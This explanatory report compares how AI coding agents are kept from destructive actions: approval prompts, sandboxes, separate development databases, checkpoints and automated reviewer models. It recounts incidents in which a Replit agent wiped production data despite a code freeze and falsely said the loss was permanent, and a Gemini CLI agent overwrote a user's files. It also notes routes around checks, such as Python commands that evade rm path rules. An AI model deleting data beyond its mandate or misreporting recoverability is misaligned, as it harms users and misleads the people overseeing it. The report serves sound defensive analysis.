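Codex's default mode requires approval for `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home folder, because the command reaches outside the project folder. Full Access mode does not block it. Claude Code treats the home folder, the root of the disk and the current project folder as critical paths, and no allow rule can approve an `rm` command that it recognizes as targeting one of them. According to Anthropic, even auto mode and bypassPermissions show a prompt for such a command in the terminal, with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. To remove this prompt from bypassPermissions, users have to set the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

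The agent could also delete either folder with a one-line Python program. Manual mode would normally prompt the user for that too, but not if the user has allowed all Python commands. The check on critical paths wouldn't help, because it covers `rm` and `rmdir`, not Python.

An approval prompt also can't stop code that runs before the prompt appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code involving code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, according to Anthropic, a downloaded project could contain a settings file with a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read the project's settings only after the user agrees.

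### What a planning-only mode blocks

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The harness blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Shell commands are harder to classify than edits because the same program can often both read and write. If auto mode is available, the automated reviewer checks these commands. Otherwise, any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands needs the user's approval. The agent could therefore still delete files during planning, but only if the reviewer or the user approved the command.

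One large exception is an interactive terminal session that the user started with bypassPermissions available. Claude Code doesn't enforce the planning restrictions there, so they depend on the model's compliance. Anthropic notes that the model is still told not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt.

Codex users who want to plan can switch to read-only mode, in which the agent needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so the agent can't get around them by rewording a command.

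When Claude Code's plan is ready, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning. Either kind of approval ends plan mode and switches the session to another permission mode, but doesn't turn the plan into a list of permitted commands. A user who chooses auto mode therefore gives up the routine prompts for everything that follows. In sessions started with bypassPermissions enabled, the first option switches to that mode instead of auto mode. Pressing Shift+Tab, the usual key for changing modes, also approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

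The later actions can depart from the plan for ordinary reasons. The model writes each command after seeing the result of the last one, so most of the commands don't exist yet when the user approves the plan. A plan to "remove unused tests" doesn't specify which tests count as unused, and files can change between planning and execution. In Gupta's case, the agent proposed creating a folder and moving his files into it, which a careful reader would have approved. He lost the files because the agent failed to create the folder and issued the move commands anyway.

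Plans expose misunderstandings better than approval prompts for individual commands do. If an agent intends to clean the live database instead of the test copy, the user is much more likely to notice this in a short plan than in the fortieth command of a long session.

### How users respond to prompts

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as prompts accumulate. It found that users approved roughly 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026, users approved 97 percent of prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented.

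Many users also write rules to reduce the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which in practice has nearly the same effect because an interpreter can run any program.

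It isn't clear whether these two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection that approval prompts give against shell commands. If they refer only to users with a rule, about half of that group did so, or 24 percent of all users. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user returns to Manual mode.

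A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Some of those sessions may well have run in those environments, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. If destructive attempts were spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of them would meet almost no prompts. Codex users faced much the same choice. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), they could either approve actions frequently or use Full Access until OpenAI released its automated reviewer in April 2026.

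Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. This can be sensible for long tasks, because a developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after a few minutes and lose little work. But deleting a folder may take less than a second, which is too fast to interrupt. Anthropic adds that it becomes harder to notice an agent going off track as agents write more ambitious commands, and that watching closely is much less practical with several agents at once.

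### What the approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. But it also concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which considerably weakens that inference.

Suppose two groups of users each see 10,000 approval prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. Careful users refuse all ten, along with 290 harmless commands because they want something done differently, so they approve 97.0 percent of the prompts. Careless users refuse the same 290 harmless commands but approve all ten dangerous ones, so they approve 97.1 percent. The approval rates are almost identical even though only the careful users stopped the dangerous commands.

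The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent is also inconclusive. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Sandboxing had also removed 84 percent of prompts, and many users had written allow rules. If those changes mainly removed prompts for harmless commands, the remaining prompts should have involved riskier commands on average, which would make a rising approval rate more worrying. It's hard to interpret the rise without knowing which prompts disappeared.

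The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is not clear evidence that users judge plans more critically than commands, because a plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers one action. If a task produces 16 prompts and the user has an independent 3 percent chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39 percent. Measured per task, users might be just as critical of commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, and "keep planning" is a normal way to ask for a revision.

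The use of allow rules and bypassPermissions shows more directly that people find prompts a burden, but not that they stop reading the prompts they still get. Somebody who allows all Python commands to avoid fifty interruptions a day may read the few remaining prompts more carefully. Either way, the rule reduces safety, because it also lets through a Python program that deletes the wrong folder.

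Even a user who isn't fatigued may read a command closely and wrongly approve it because they don't understand it. Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect users of Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. It relied on a virtual machine instead. Coding agents now have users like this too, including Gupta, a product manager. Showing them fewer prompts wouldn't help them understand the ones that remain.

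Anthropic also had a reason to make prompts look bad, because it published the August figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with its automated reviewer. Still, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Some people evidently do review that way, but an average approval rate doesn't show how many.

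Measuring attention requires prompts whose correct answer is known. Anthropic has run one such test, in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command that had replaced an ordinary one. To show that fatigue is the cause, researchers would also need to randomly assign people to see few or many prompts before the dangerous one, preferably while they work on projects they care about. During ordinary use, vendors could measure how long users look at each prompt, whether that time shrinks during a session, and how often users approve a deletion and then try to restore the files. If they also rated a random sample of real prompts for danger, they could report separately how often users approve the dangerous ones.

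## Sandboxes and separate development databases

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, and so limits the harm when a user approves the wrong command or a broad allow rule lets it through. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limits while the command runs, so they hold even if every earlier check failed. Replit applied a similar idea to live data by giving each application two databases, one for the agent to work on and one for customers.

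### How the operating system refuses a command

A program can delete a file only through the operating system, which first checks whether the program has permission. Normally, a command that an agent starts has all the permissions of the agent's user, but in a sandbox it starts with fewer.

Suppose an agent working in a project folder called "shop" runs a command that would delete the user's photos, which are in a different folder. When the command tries to delete the first photo, the operating system blocks the deletion and returns an error, because this command may only change files in "shop". The harness adds the error to the conversation, and the model can then try another approach or request approval to run the command outside the sandbox.

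A sandbox blocks a forbidden action whether the model misunderstood the task or followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The wording of the command doesn't matter either, which removes the main weakness of permission rules. A one-line Python program that deletes the photos gets the same error as `rm -rf`, because both make the same request to the operating system. According to Anthropic, the boundary also holds when an approved command does more than its name suggests. For example, a script called "clean-build" might have the wrong folder written into it.

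In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains that the limits also apply to every program the first command starts. If a test script calls a second script that deletes files, the deletion is subject to the same limits.

Network limits work similarly. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox gets a separate network with no direct outside connection. It can connect only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against an approved list.

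### Where the sandbox is on from the start

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, where they can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders and have no network access. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (2025), working outside OpenAI, found the same default limits on macOS and Linux.

Codex's sandboxing technology depends on the operating system. On macOS, it uses Apple's built-in Seatbelt. For Linux, OpenAI's system card of February 2026 named Landlock, which restricts the files a program can use, and seccomp, which restricts the kinds of requests it can make to the operating system. OpenAI has since replaced Landlock in the default setup with bubblewrap, which gives each command its own limited view of the files.

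Windows had no ready-made equivalent. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or turn on Full Access. Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, offered a stronger boundary, but Wiesen rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools, and because the Home editions of Windows don't include it.

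The version he describes creates two extra Windows accounts and runs the agent's commands under them. A command can change a file only if both the account and a special sandbox identity have permission. Codex grants that identity access only in the project folder and any other folders the user adds. Windows Firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of the two accounts.

Setting this up requires administrator rights. An earlier prototype didn't, but it limited network access through settings that some programs ignore. OpenAI still lists an "unelevated" version as an option, so Windows users with the sandbox on may not all have equally strong network protection.

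Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on with `/sandbox`. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The Linux version also works on Windows through WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, but commands that run directly on Windows are not sandboxed. When the sandbox is on, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the list of approved network addresses starts empty.

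Even when a user has turned the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required component is missing. The user or an administrator can change a setting to make Claude Code stop instead. Codex warns at startup if bubblewrap is missing on Linux and tries a bundled substitute.

Tracebit's finding that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default dates from July 2025, and Google may have changed the default since then.

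| Product | Sandbox by default | What enforces it | Network at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | On | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux; OpenAI's own design on Windows | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | On | A container that OpenAI hosts | Off once the agent starts work |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Off | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2; nothing on native Windows | No approved addresses once the sandbox is on |
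| Claude Code in the cloud | On | A virtual machine that Anthropic manages | A default list of approved addresses |
| Gemini CLI | Off in July 2025 | Sandboxes that the user can turn on | No sandbox limit in July 2025 |

The two local defaults also differ in what they cover. The Codex sandbox applies to commands and the agent's built-in file operations, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file-editing and web-fetching tools follow the permission rules instead, and helper programs that Claude Code starts run with the user's full access.

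In new Codex sessions, the operating system confines the agent and the user decides on exceptions. New Claude Code sessions that start in auto mode rely mainly on the automated reviewer and have no isolation unless the user adds it. Anthropic treats isolation as a useful extra in auto mode but as essential in bypassPermissions mode, where the built-in sandbox isn't enough because it leaves too much unconfined.

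### Fewer prompts inside a firmer boundary

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced the sandbox on 20 October 2025 and reported that it had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight.

The reduction is possible because the harness no longer has to predict what a command will do. Without a sandbox, a command such as "run the tests" could change any file the user can change, so it is safer to ask the user first. Inside a sandbox, the only local files the command can change are those in the project, so the harness can let it run. Most of the remaining prompts are for commands that need access outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the same reason for letting Codex work alone inside its sandbox, and adds that this reduces approval fatigue.

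In Claude Code, the sandbox reduces permission prompts through a setting called auto-allow, which approves most commands that run inside it. Commands that change project files then run without a prompt even in Manual mode, though deny rules and the special check on critical paths still apply. Users can instead keep the regular prompts while the sandbox is on, which gives two layers of protection but barely reduces the number of prompts.

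Anthropic said that sandboxing "safely" reduced prompts by 84 percent, but that figure measures only interruptions. The company did not publish how often its staff lost data before and after sandboxing. Its staff may also work differently from outside customers, who get the reduction only if they turn the sandbox on.

A sandbox can even increase the number of accidents while reducing the total loss. Suppose agents attempt 100 destructive actions in a year, 80 inside the project folder and 20 elsewhere on the computer. If users see prompts and stop half of each group, 40 accidents happen inside the folder and ten outside it. With a sandbox and auto-allow, the operating system blocks all 20 outside attempts, but nobody reviews the 80 inside, so accidents rise from 50 to 80.

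If an accident inside the project costs $1,000 on average and one outside costs $20,000, the sandbox cuts the yearly loss from $240,000 to $80,000. If an accident inside the project costs $5,000, the loss is $400,000 with or without the sandbox, and if it costs more, the sandbox increases the loss. These numbers are invented, but they show why the trade works best for projects that the user can easily restore. A developer whose project folder holds the only copy of some research data might reasonably keep the regular prompts on as well.

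Some ordinary tools don't work inside a sandbox. When a command fails for that reason, Claude Code may propose running it again without one. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt labeled "unsandboxed" and decides. In auto mode, the automated reviewer decides, and in bypassPermissions the command runs without asking. Users and administrators can remove this option, but then some commands will never work. Codex users can also approve rerunning a command with full access after it fails inside the sandbox.

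### A virtual machine for people who don't read shell commands

The safety of an exception depends on the judgment of the person who grants it. Anthropic didn't expect Claude Cowork's office users to judge shell commands, so it wanted to give them a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on their approval.

The first version of Cowork ran the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a second computer inside the user's own, with its own Linux system and files. On the real computer, the agent could see only the folder the user chose to share and Cowork's own settings folder. Passwords and other credentials stayed in the real computer's password store, outside the virtual machine.

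In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines for each command whether to apply the boundary. A tired user can approve an exception, so the boundary depends partly on the user's attention. Anthropic says that no component in the original Cowork design was allowed to make an exception.

The program that runs the agent's loop was originally inside the virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved that program out to run directly on the user's computer, where the agent can still answer the user and help with the fault. The code that the agent writes and runs stays in the virtual machine, and Anthropic judged that the change reduced security only slightly. It also moved out local connectors, the add-on programs that link the agent to other software, and these are now treated like any other program the user installs.

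A virtual machine takes longer to start than a sandboxed command, which is one reason not to use one for developers who run hundreds of short commands. It also cuts the agent off from the tools on the user's computer, the same problem that led Wiesen to reject Windows Sandbox. Anthropic's principle is that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to supervise the agent, but its products no longer separate users so clearly by that ability. A product manager like Gupta who installs Claude Code on Windows today has to set up WSL2 or a container to get an operating-system sandbox, while a Cowork user on Windows gets a virtual machine automatically.

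Companies found that the isolation interfered with their security monitoring. Many of them install software that watches the programs on every employee's computer, but it can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single running program. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A security team might therefore learn that an agent had deleted a shared folder only after it was gone, whereas a conventional program doing the same thing could have set off an alarm.

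### What the agent can still reach

A sandbox has to let the agent change the files it is working on, so it can't protect them from the agent. Cowork reduces this risk by letting users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option should stop an agent from deleting old invoices while tidying up, but it probably offers less protection against overwriting them.

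The project's saved history is the most valuable thing inside a coding agent's sandbox. Codex makes Git's folder read-only, which protects that history but means the agent has to go outside the sandbox to save a new version. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes only to certain settings and automatic scripts in that folder, so the agent can save versions without interruption, but the sandbox doesn't specifically protect those versions from a mistaken command.

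Gupta's accident may instead have happened outside the workspace. He wanted a new folder to replace the old one, and it would naturally sit beside the old one, outside the workspace. If the agent was moving the files there, a sandbox like the one in Codex would have blocked every move, and the files would have stayed in the old folder. If the destination was inside the workspace, the sandbox would have allowed the moves, and the files would have overwritten one another just as they did.

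Credentials let an agent act on other computers. By default, sandboxed commands in Codex and Claude Code can read most files on the user's machine, including files with passwords and access keys. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to name each one. If a command has network access and a key to a company's cloud storage, it can delete files there, because the sandbox on the user's laptop doesn't control what the storage service does with the request.

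Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key only in requests to addresses that the user has chosen. This prevents the command from copying the key or sending it elsewhere, but requests to those addresses still have the key's full permissions, so the agent can delete data if the key allows it. A key with fewer permissions can prevent this, and Anthropic notes that companies can use an agent much more widely if it can only read a live database.

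The cloud versions keep more of these keys away from the agent. In Codex's cloud service, OpenAI prepares the container with network access and any secrets the user has configured, then removes the secrets and disconnects the network before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the key to the user's code on GitHub stays outside the virtual machine. A separate service adds the key to approved requests. Among other things, it checks that the agent pushes only to the branch configured for that session, so a mistaken overwrite could damage that branch but not the main version of the program.

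But useful work often requires some of this access. For instance, an agent might discover halfway through a task that it needs a software package that isn't installed. OpenAI launched Codex's cloud service with the network off and no way to turn it on. According to OpenAI, users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. OpenAI now lets users decide for each project which sites the agent may contact.

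Most database clients don't use Claude Code's proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an approved address. This gives a remote customer database considerable protection from a mistaken command. But a user who wants help with a database has to let the relevant command run outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. The customer database therefore loses this protection during the work that puts it at risk, unless the agent connects to a separate database that it can safely damage.

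### Replit's two databases

Replit responded to the SaaStr accident by separating development databases from production databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, every application starts with a development database, where the agent can create and change tables. When the user publishes the application, Replit normally creates a separate production database for live data.

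The application finds its database through the `DATABASE_URL` setting, which has one value in the workspace and another in the published application. Commands the agent runs while building therefore go to the development database, so the model doesn't have to pick the right one. The agent can view live data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that it can't change. This lets it investigate, for example, why a customer's order is missing.

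The agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as new columns or deleted tables, reach the production database when the user publishes again. Replit first flags any changes that could remove live data, and the user can test the application on a temporary copy of the production database with the changes already made. Replit applies them to the real production database only after the user approves.

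These updates carry over the database's structure but not its records. If the agent deletes every row from a development table of executives, publishing leaves the live rows alone because the structure hasn't changed. But if the agent deletes the table itself, the next update will delete the live table too unless the user refuses. Renaming is a subtler risk. If the agent renames a column from "email" to "contact", Replit asks the user to confirm that this is a rename. Without that confirmation, the update drops the old column and all the addresses in it.

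The arrangement still depends on an approval prompt at one point. This prompt is better than most because it appears once per update and highlights the changes that could lose data. But many of Replit's customers have never managed a database and may not understand a warning about a dropped column.

The separation also does not cover all data. Replit manages only its own databases, so a user who connects one from another company has to arrange protection there. If the workspace and the published application use the same outside connection, the agent's commands can reach live records. Some older applications also used a single Replit database for both development and production. On 8 June 2026, Replit shut down the old databases that copied applications shared with their originals, but its documentation still includes instructions for recognizing and fixing an application that uses one database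 for both.

The published program can write to the live database because it needs to record new orders. If the agent writes a faulty clean-up routine and the user publishes it, the routine runs with the same access. Keeping the development database separate from the live one gives the user a chance to catch the fault in testing, but it does not stop published code from deleting records.

SaaStr concluded that the new system would have prevented its loss entirely. That is right for a published application with live records in a production database. The agent would have received the same empty query results and might have issued the same destructive commands, but the commands would have wiped test data.

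The conclusion is less certain if Lemkin had not yet published the application in Replit's sense. Under the current rules, an unpublished application has only a development database, the one place where the agent is free to delete data. The executives' records would have been stored there, and Lemkin would have needed the rollback, as he did in July 2025.

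## Checkpoints and rollback

When a destructive command gets past every check and boundary, the user's loss depends on how much they can restore. Replit, Claude Code and Gemini CLI let users return to checkpoints, but each tool saves different things at different times.

### How Replit saves code and data together

Replit listed checkpoint previews and "time travel" through a project's history in its changelog of 16 May 2025, two months before Lemkin's accident. Replit could already return code to an earlier version with Git. Data was harder to handle, because old code may expect a table or column that the current database no longer has.

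Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, explained when the feature launched that each Replit checkpoint pairs a version of the code with a moment in the database's history. Neon keeps a history of every change to a database, typically for up to seven days, and can reconstruct the contents at any moment in that period.

When a user wants to see the application as it was, say, three days ago, Neon creates a branch, a second version of the database that starts from its contents at that time. The branch shares stored data with the original and keeps only later changes separately, so Neon can create it almost instantly. Replit then runs the old code against the branch, so the user can try the old version without affecting current data. If the user decides to roll back, Replit makes the branch the application's main database.

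According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes installed packages, settings, and the agent's conversation and memory. The agent creates one after finishing a feature or reaching a milestone, and before it tries to fix a critical error. A user who rolls back too far can roll forward again, but making changes after the rollback puts the later checkpoints on a separate branch of the history. Replit also keeps a backup of each application's Git history in case the original becomes corrupted.

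Replit's instructions conflict on whether a rollback restores the database by default. One page says a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects it as an extra option, but the newer *Data recovery* says the files, the development database and the agent's memory all return to the checkpoint together. The confirmation dialog lists what the rollback will change, so it is worth reading before clicking.

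### Claude Code and Gemini CLI

Anthropic introduced checkpoints for Claude Code in *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (29 September 2025). Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, without any setup, and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The user can type `/rewind`, pick an earlier prompt, and restore the files, the conversation or both.

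Claude Code tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent deletes or moves a file with a shell command, `/rewind` can't undo it. Anthropic says a rewind also skips files that are links and doesn't restore most edits by subagents, the helper agents that take on parts of a task. Shell deletions are a particular problem in acceptEdits mode, where `rm` runs inside the project without a prompt, so the user can't refuse the deletion or rewind it afterwards. Anthropic recommends using Git as well.

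Saving one checkpoint per prompt also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. A user who sends a single prompt and comes back two hours later has one restore point, from before the work began. Rewinding to it removes the agent's good edits along with the bad one.

Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default, and the user enables them in a settings file. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, once they are on, the harness takes a snapshot whenever the user approves a tool that modifies files, such as `write_file` or `replace`. The snapshot covers the whole project, including files the agent never touched. Gemini CLI stores it in a separate Git repository in the user's home folder, so it doesn't interfere with the project's Git history. The `/restore` command brings back the files and the conversation.

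Gemini CLI also has a `/rewind` command, which reverts only the changes made by the agent's edit tools, according to Google's *Rewind*.

Many individual users can no longer use either command. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving Google's free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026, while enterprise customers and holders of paid keys would keep access. Google offered Antigravity CLI to those losing access, but didn't promise that it would have every old feature at launch. The announcement names four critical features that carried over. Checkpointing isn't one of them, but Antigravity CLI may still have it.

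### What each tool can restore

| Restore function | Edits by the agent's own tools | Changes by shell commands | Databases | Effects on outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit checkpoint rollback | Yes | Yes, to project files | Development only | No |
| Replit point-in-time restore | No | No | Production only | No |
| Claude Code `/rewind` | Yes, except most subagent edits and linked files | No | No | No |
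| Gemini CLI `/restore`, if enabled | Yes | Only changes to project files since a snapshot | No | No |
| Gemini CLI `/rewind` | Yes | No | No | No |

A broader restore can be riskier. GitHub warns that rewinding in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, returns the entire workspace to an earlier state. This undoes changes made by shell commands, but it also reverts the user's manual edits and deletes any files created since the snapshot. A user who has been editing alongside the agent could lose more from the restore than from the agent's mistake.

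This trade-off comes from how the tools record changes. Claude Code tracks changes made through the agent's editing tools, so it can usually leave the user's edits alone, but it misses changes made by shell commands. A snapshot of the whole folder includes the results of every command but doesn't record who made each change.

### Would checkpoints have saved Gupta's files?

Gemini CLI's checkpoints, as documented, would probably not have let Gupta recover his overwritten files. An early version of Google's *Checkpointing documentation* describes the feature as disabled by default, so he would have had to turn it on first. Google's example checkpoint name contains the date 22 June 2025, which suggests that the feature existed when he lost his files a month later.

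Turning on checkpointing might not have been enough. The agent used shell commands when it tried and failed to create the folder and when it moved the files, but Google's two examples of tools that trigger a snapshot are both file-editing tools. Google's wording doesn't rule out other tools. If shell commands don't trigger a snapshot, though, Gemini CLI would have moved the files without saving anything first.

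With checkpoints enabled, Gupta's protection would have depended on whether he happened to need an unrelated edit beforehand. If he had approved a small correction to a text file in the same project an hour before the move, Gemini CLI would have saved the whole project just before making that correction. After the accident, `/restore` would have brought back every file as it was then, and he would have lost only an hour of changes.

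The `/rewind` commands in Gemini CLI and Claude Code would not have helped, because neither undoes changes made by shell commands. A copy of the folder in another location would have protected him with any of these tools.

### What Lemkin recovered, and how he nearly didn't

Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's database to an earlier state, including the executive and company records that the agent had wiped. It could restore live records because the application used one database for everything.

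Reports differ on who carried out the restore. Lemkin's post suggests he did, while a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restore from backup and blamed "hallucination" for the agent's claim that the loss was permanent. None of these accounts gives the age of the restored copy, so it isn't clear whether Lemkin lost any recent entries.

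The agent's false statement was dangerous because a restore function only helps a user who tries it in time. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July and reported the next day that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent and spent eight days rebuilding the records by hand, Neon's seven-day history might no longer have included the time before the deletion. He would probably have learned of the backups sooner, because Masad, the chief executive, publicly mentioned them on 20 July, but a less prominent customer couldn't count on a reply from him.

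Suppose a rollback undoes 90 percent of the damage whenever someone uses it. If half of the affected users don't try it because the agent tells them it won't work, the average recovery across all affected users is 45 percent. Correcting the agent's answer would double that average to 90 percent.

The correct recovery method has also changed since 2025. Replit now separates the development and production databases, so a checkpoint rollback never affects production data. A user in Lemkin's position with a published application would need point-in-time restore instead, and an agent working from old documentation could wrongly recommend a rollback.

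### How far back a user can go

Replit turns on point-in-time restore when it creates a production database. Users can restore the database to any second within the recovery window, which is seven days by default. Every plan allows windows from six hours to seven days, and users can also turn the feature off. Only customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can choose 28 days, and Replit cuts the window to seven days if they move down to the cheaper Core plan.

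Users can also schedule one full backup a day. Replit keeps these backups for seven days on the Core plan, while Pro, Teams and Enterprise customers can choose 7, 14 or 28 days. Replit charges for the storage that the history and backups use, but not separately for rolling back a development database. If someone removes an entire production database, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days, according to Replit's *Production Databases*.

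The longer window matters most for mistakes that nobody notices right away. Suppose an agent writes a clean-up routine that wrongly deletes the records of customers who haven't ordered for a year, and the owner discovers this after 12 days. A Core subscriber can no longer restore the database to before the deletion. A Pro subscriber who selected a 28-day window can, but would also lose 12 days of new orders.

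Users therefore lose the legitimate changes made between the restore point and the restore. For example, a shop receives ten orders an hour, day and night. At 17:00 a faulty routine deletes all existing orders, and the owner notices at 20:00. Restoring to the second before 17:00 loses the 30 orders that arrived afterwards. Restoring the midnight backup loses all 200 orders received since midnight. In either case the owner should export the new orders first, because point-in-time restore can't go forward again and only Replit's support staff can retrieve the data that a backup replaced.

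Development checkpoints have no fixed schedule, so how much work a rollback loses depends on when the agent last created one. If the agent has worked for 90 minutes on an unfinished feature, the latest checkpoint may be 90 minutes old.

### What stays the same after a restore

Recovery reduces the damage from a destructive action but does not make another one less likely. Restoring the shop's database leaves the faulty routine in the published code, and it can delete the orders again. Replit advises users who want the code and database to match to restore the database, roll back the code to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

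The agent can also repeat its mistake after a restore, because the model's weights haven't changed and restoring the conversation removes any discussion of what went wrong. Google warns that the model loses all memory of the removed exchanges. Gemini CLI's `/restore` also proposes the original tool call again, which is convenient if the user wants to modify it but risky if they approve it out of habit. Claude Code can restore only the files, which keeps the discussion in the model's input. The Register reported that Lemkin resumed work on 19 July and complained the next day that the agent had violated another code freeze.

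Checkpoints may lead users to take more risks. Anthropic promoted them as a way to pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". If restoring a checkpoint undoes 90 percent of the damage but users delegate so much more work that accidents triple, total losses would fall to 30 percent of their earlier level instead of 10 percent. If it undoes only half, perhaps because many accidents involve shell commands, a doubling of accidents would cancel the benefit.

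Some harm falls outside what a checkpoint covers, so a rollback can't undo it. If an agent publishes a password, restoring the file doesn't remove copies other people have made, so the user has to change the password. A rollback also can't recall an email that has reached 500 customers.

Restoring a database doesn't undo actions outside it, and can make matters worse by erasing the record of them. Suppose an application emails 500 customers at 14:10 and marks each one as notified, and the owner then restores the database to its 14:00 state. The marks disappear, and the application may send all 500 emails again. An order can also vanish from the restored database even though the customer's card payment went through. Replit tells users to consider outside services before rolling back, but users may have to compare the restored data with each service's records by hand.

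## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

A rollback can't undo every kind of harm, so the harness has to stop some actions before they run. Human approval often failed to stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a mode in which a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, reviews most shell commands. Codex's Auto-review, released that April, reviews only requests to leave the sandbox.

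### How auto mode reviews an action

Many actions never reach the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review, because Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing routine coding and expected users to check edits through version control. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

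The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. The command runs if the classifier allows it. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most commands pass the first stage, so few incur the time and cost of reasoning.

If a user writes "clean up old branches", the agent might prepare a command that deletes a batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same program) from the team's server. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under Anthropic's current rules, "you can force-push" doesn't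 authorize a forced push unless the user also names the branch.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might contain a persuasive but wrong justification, or tool output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

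*Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that this choice also hides the agent's stated reason for an action. Anthropic concedes that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Claude Code now fills one such gap by running `git status` before a command that could discard unsaved work and passing the result to the classifier.

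When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

A reviewer of this kind might have helped Lemkin. Claude Code's classifier treats a limit the user types, such as "don't push", as a reason to block, so his freeze would have affected the harness's decision as well as the model's input. It would have helped Gupta less, because the error message about his missing folder was tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive, and the move commands looked harmless.

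### How Auto-review guards the sandbox boundary

Codex already confines its agent to a sandbox by default, so OpenAI gave its reviewer a narrower job. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps the same limits, but a second agent replaces the user in reviewing requests, such as those to run shell commands that need wider access, make blocked network connections or edit files outside the permitted folders.

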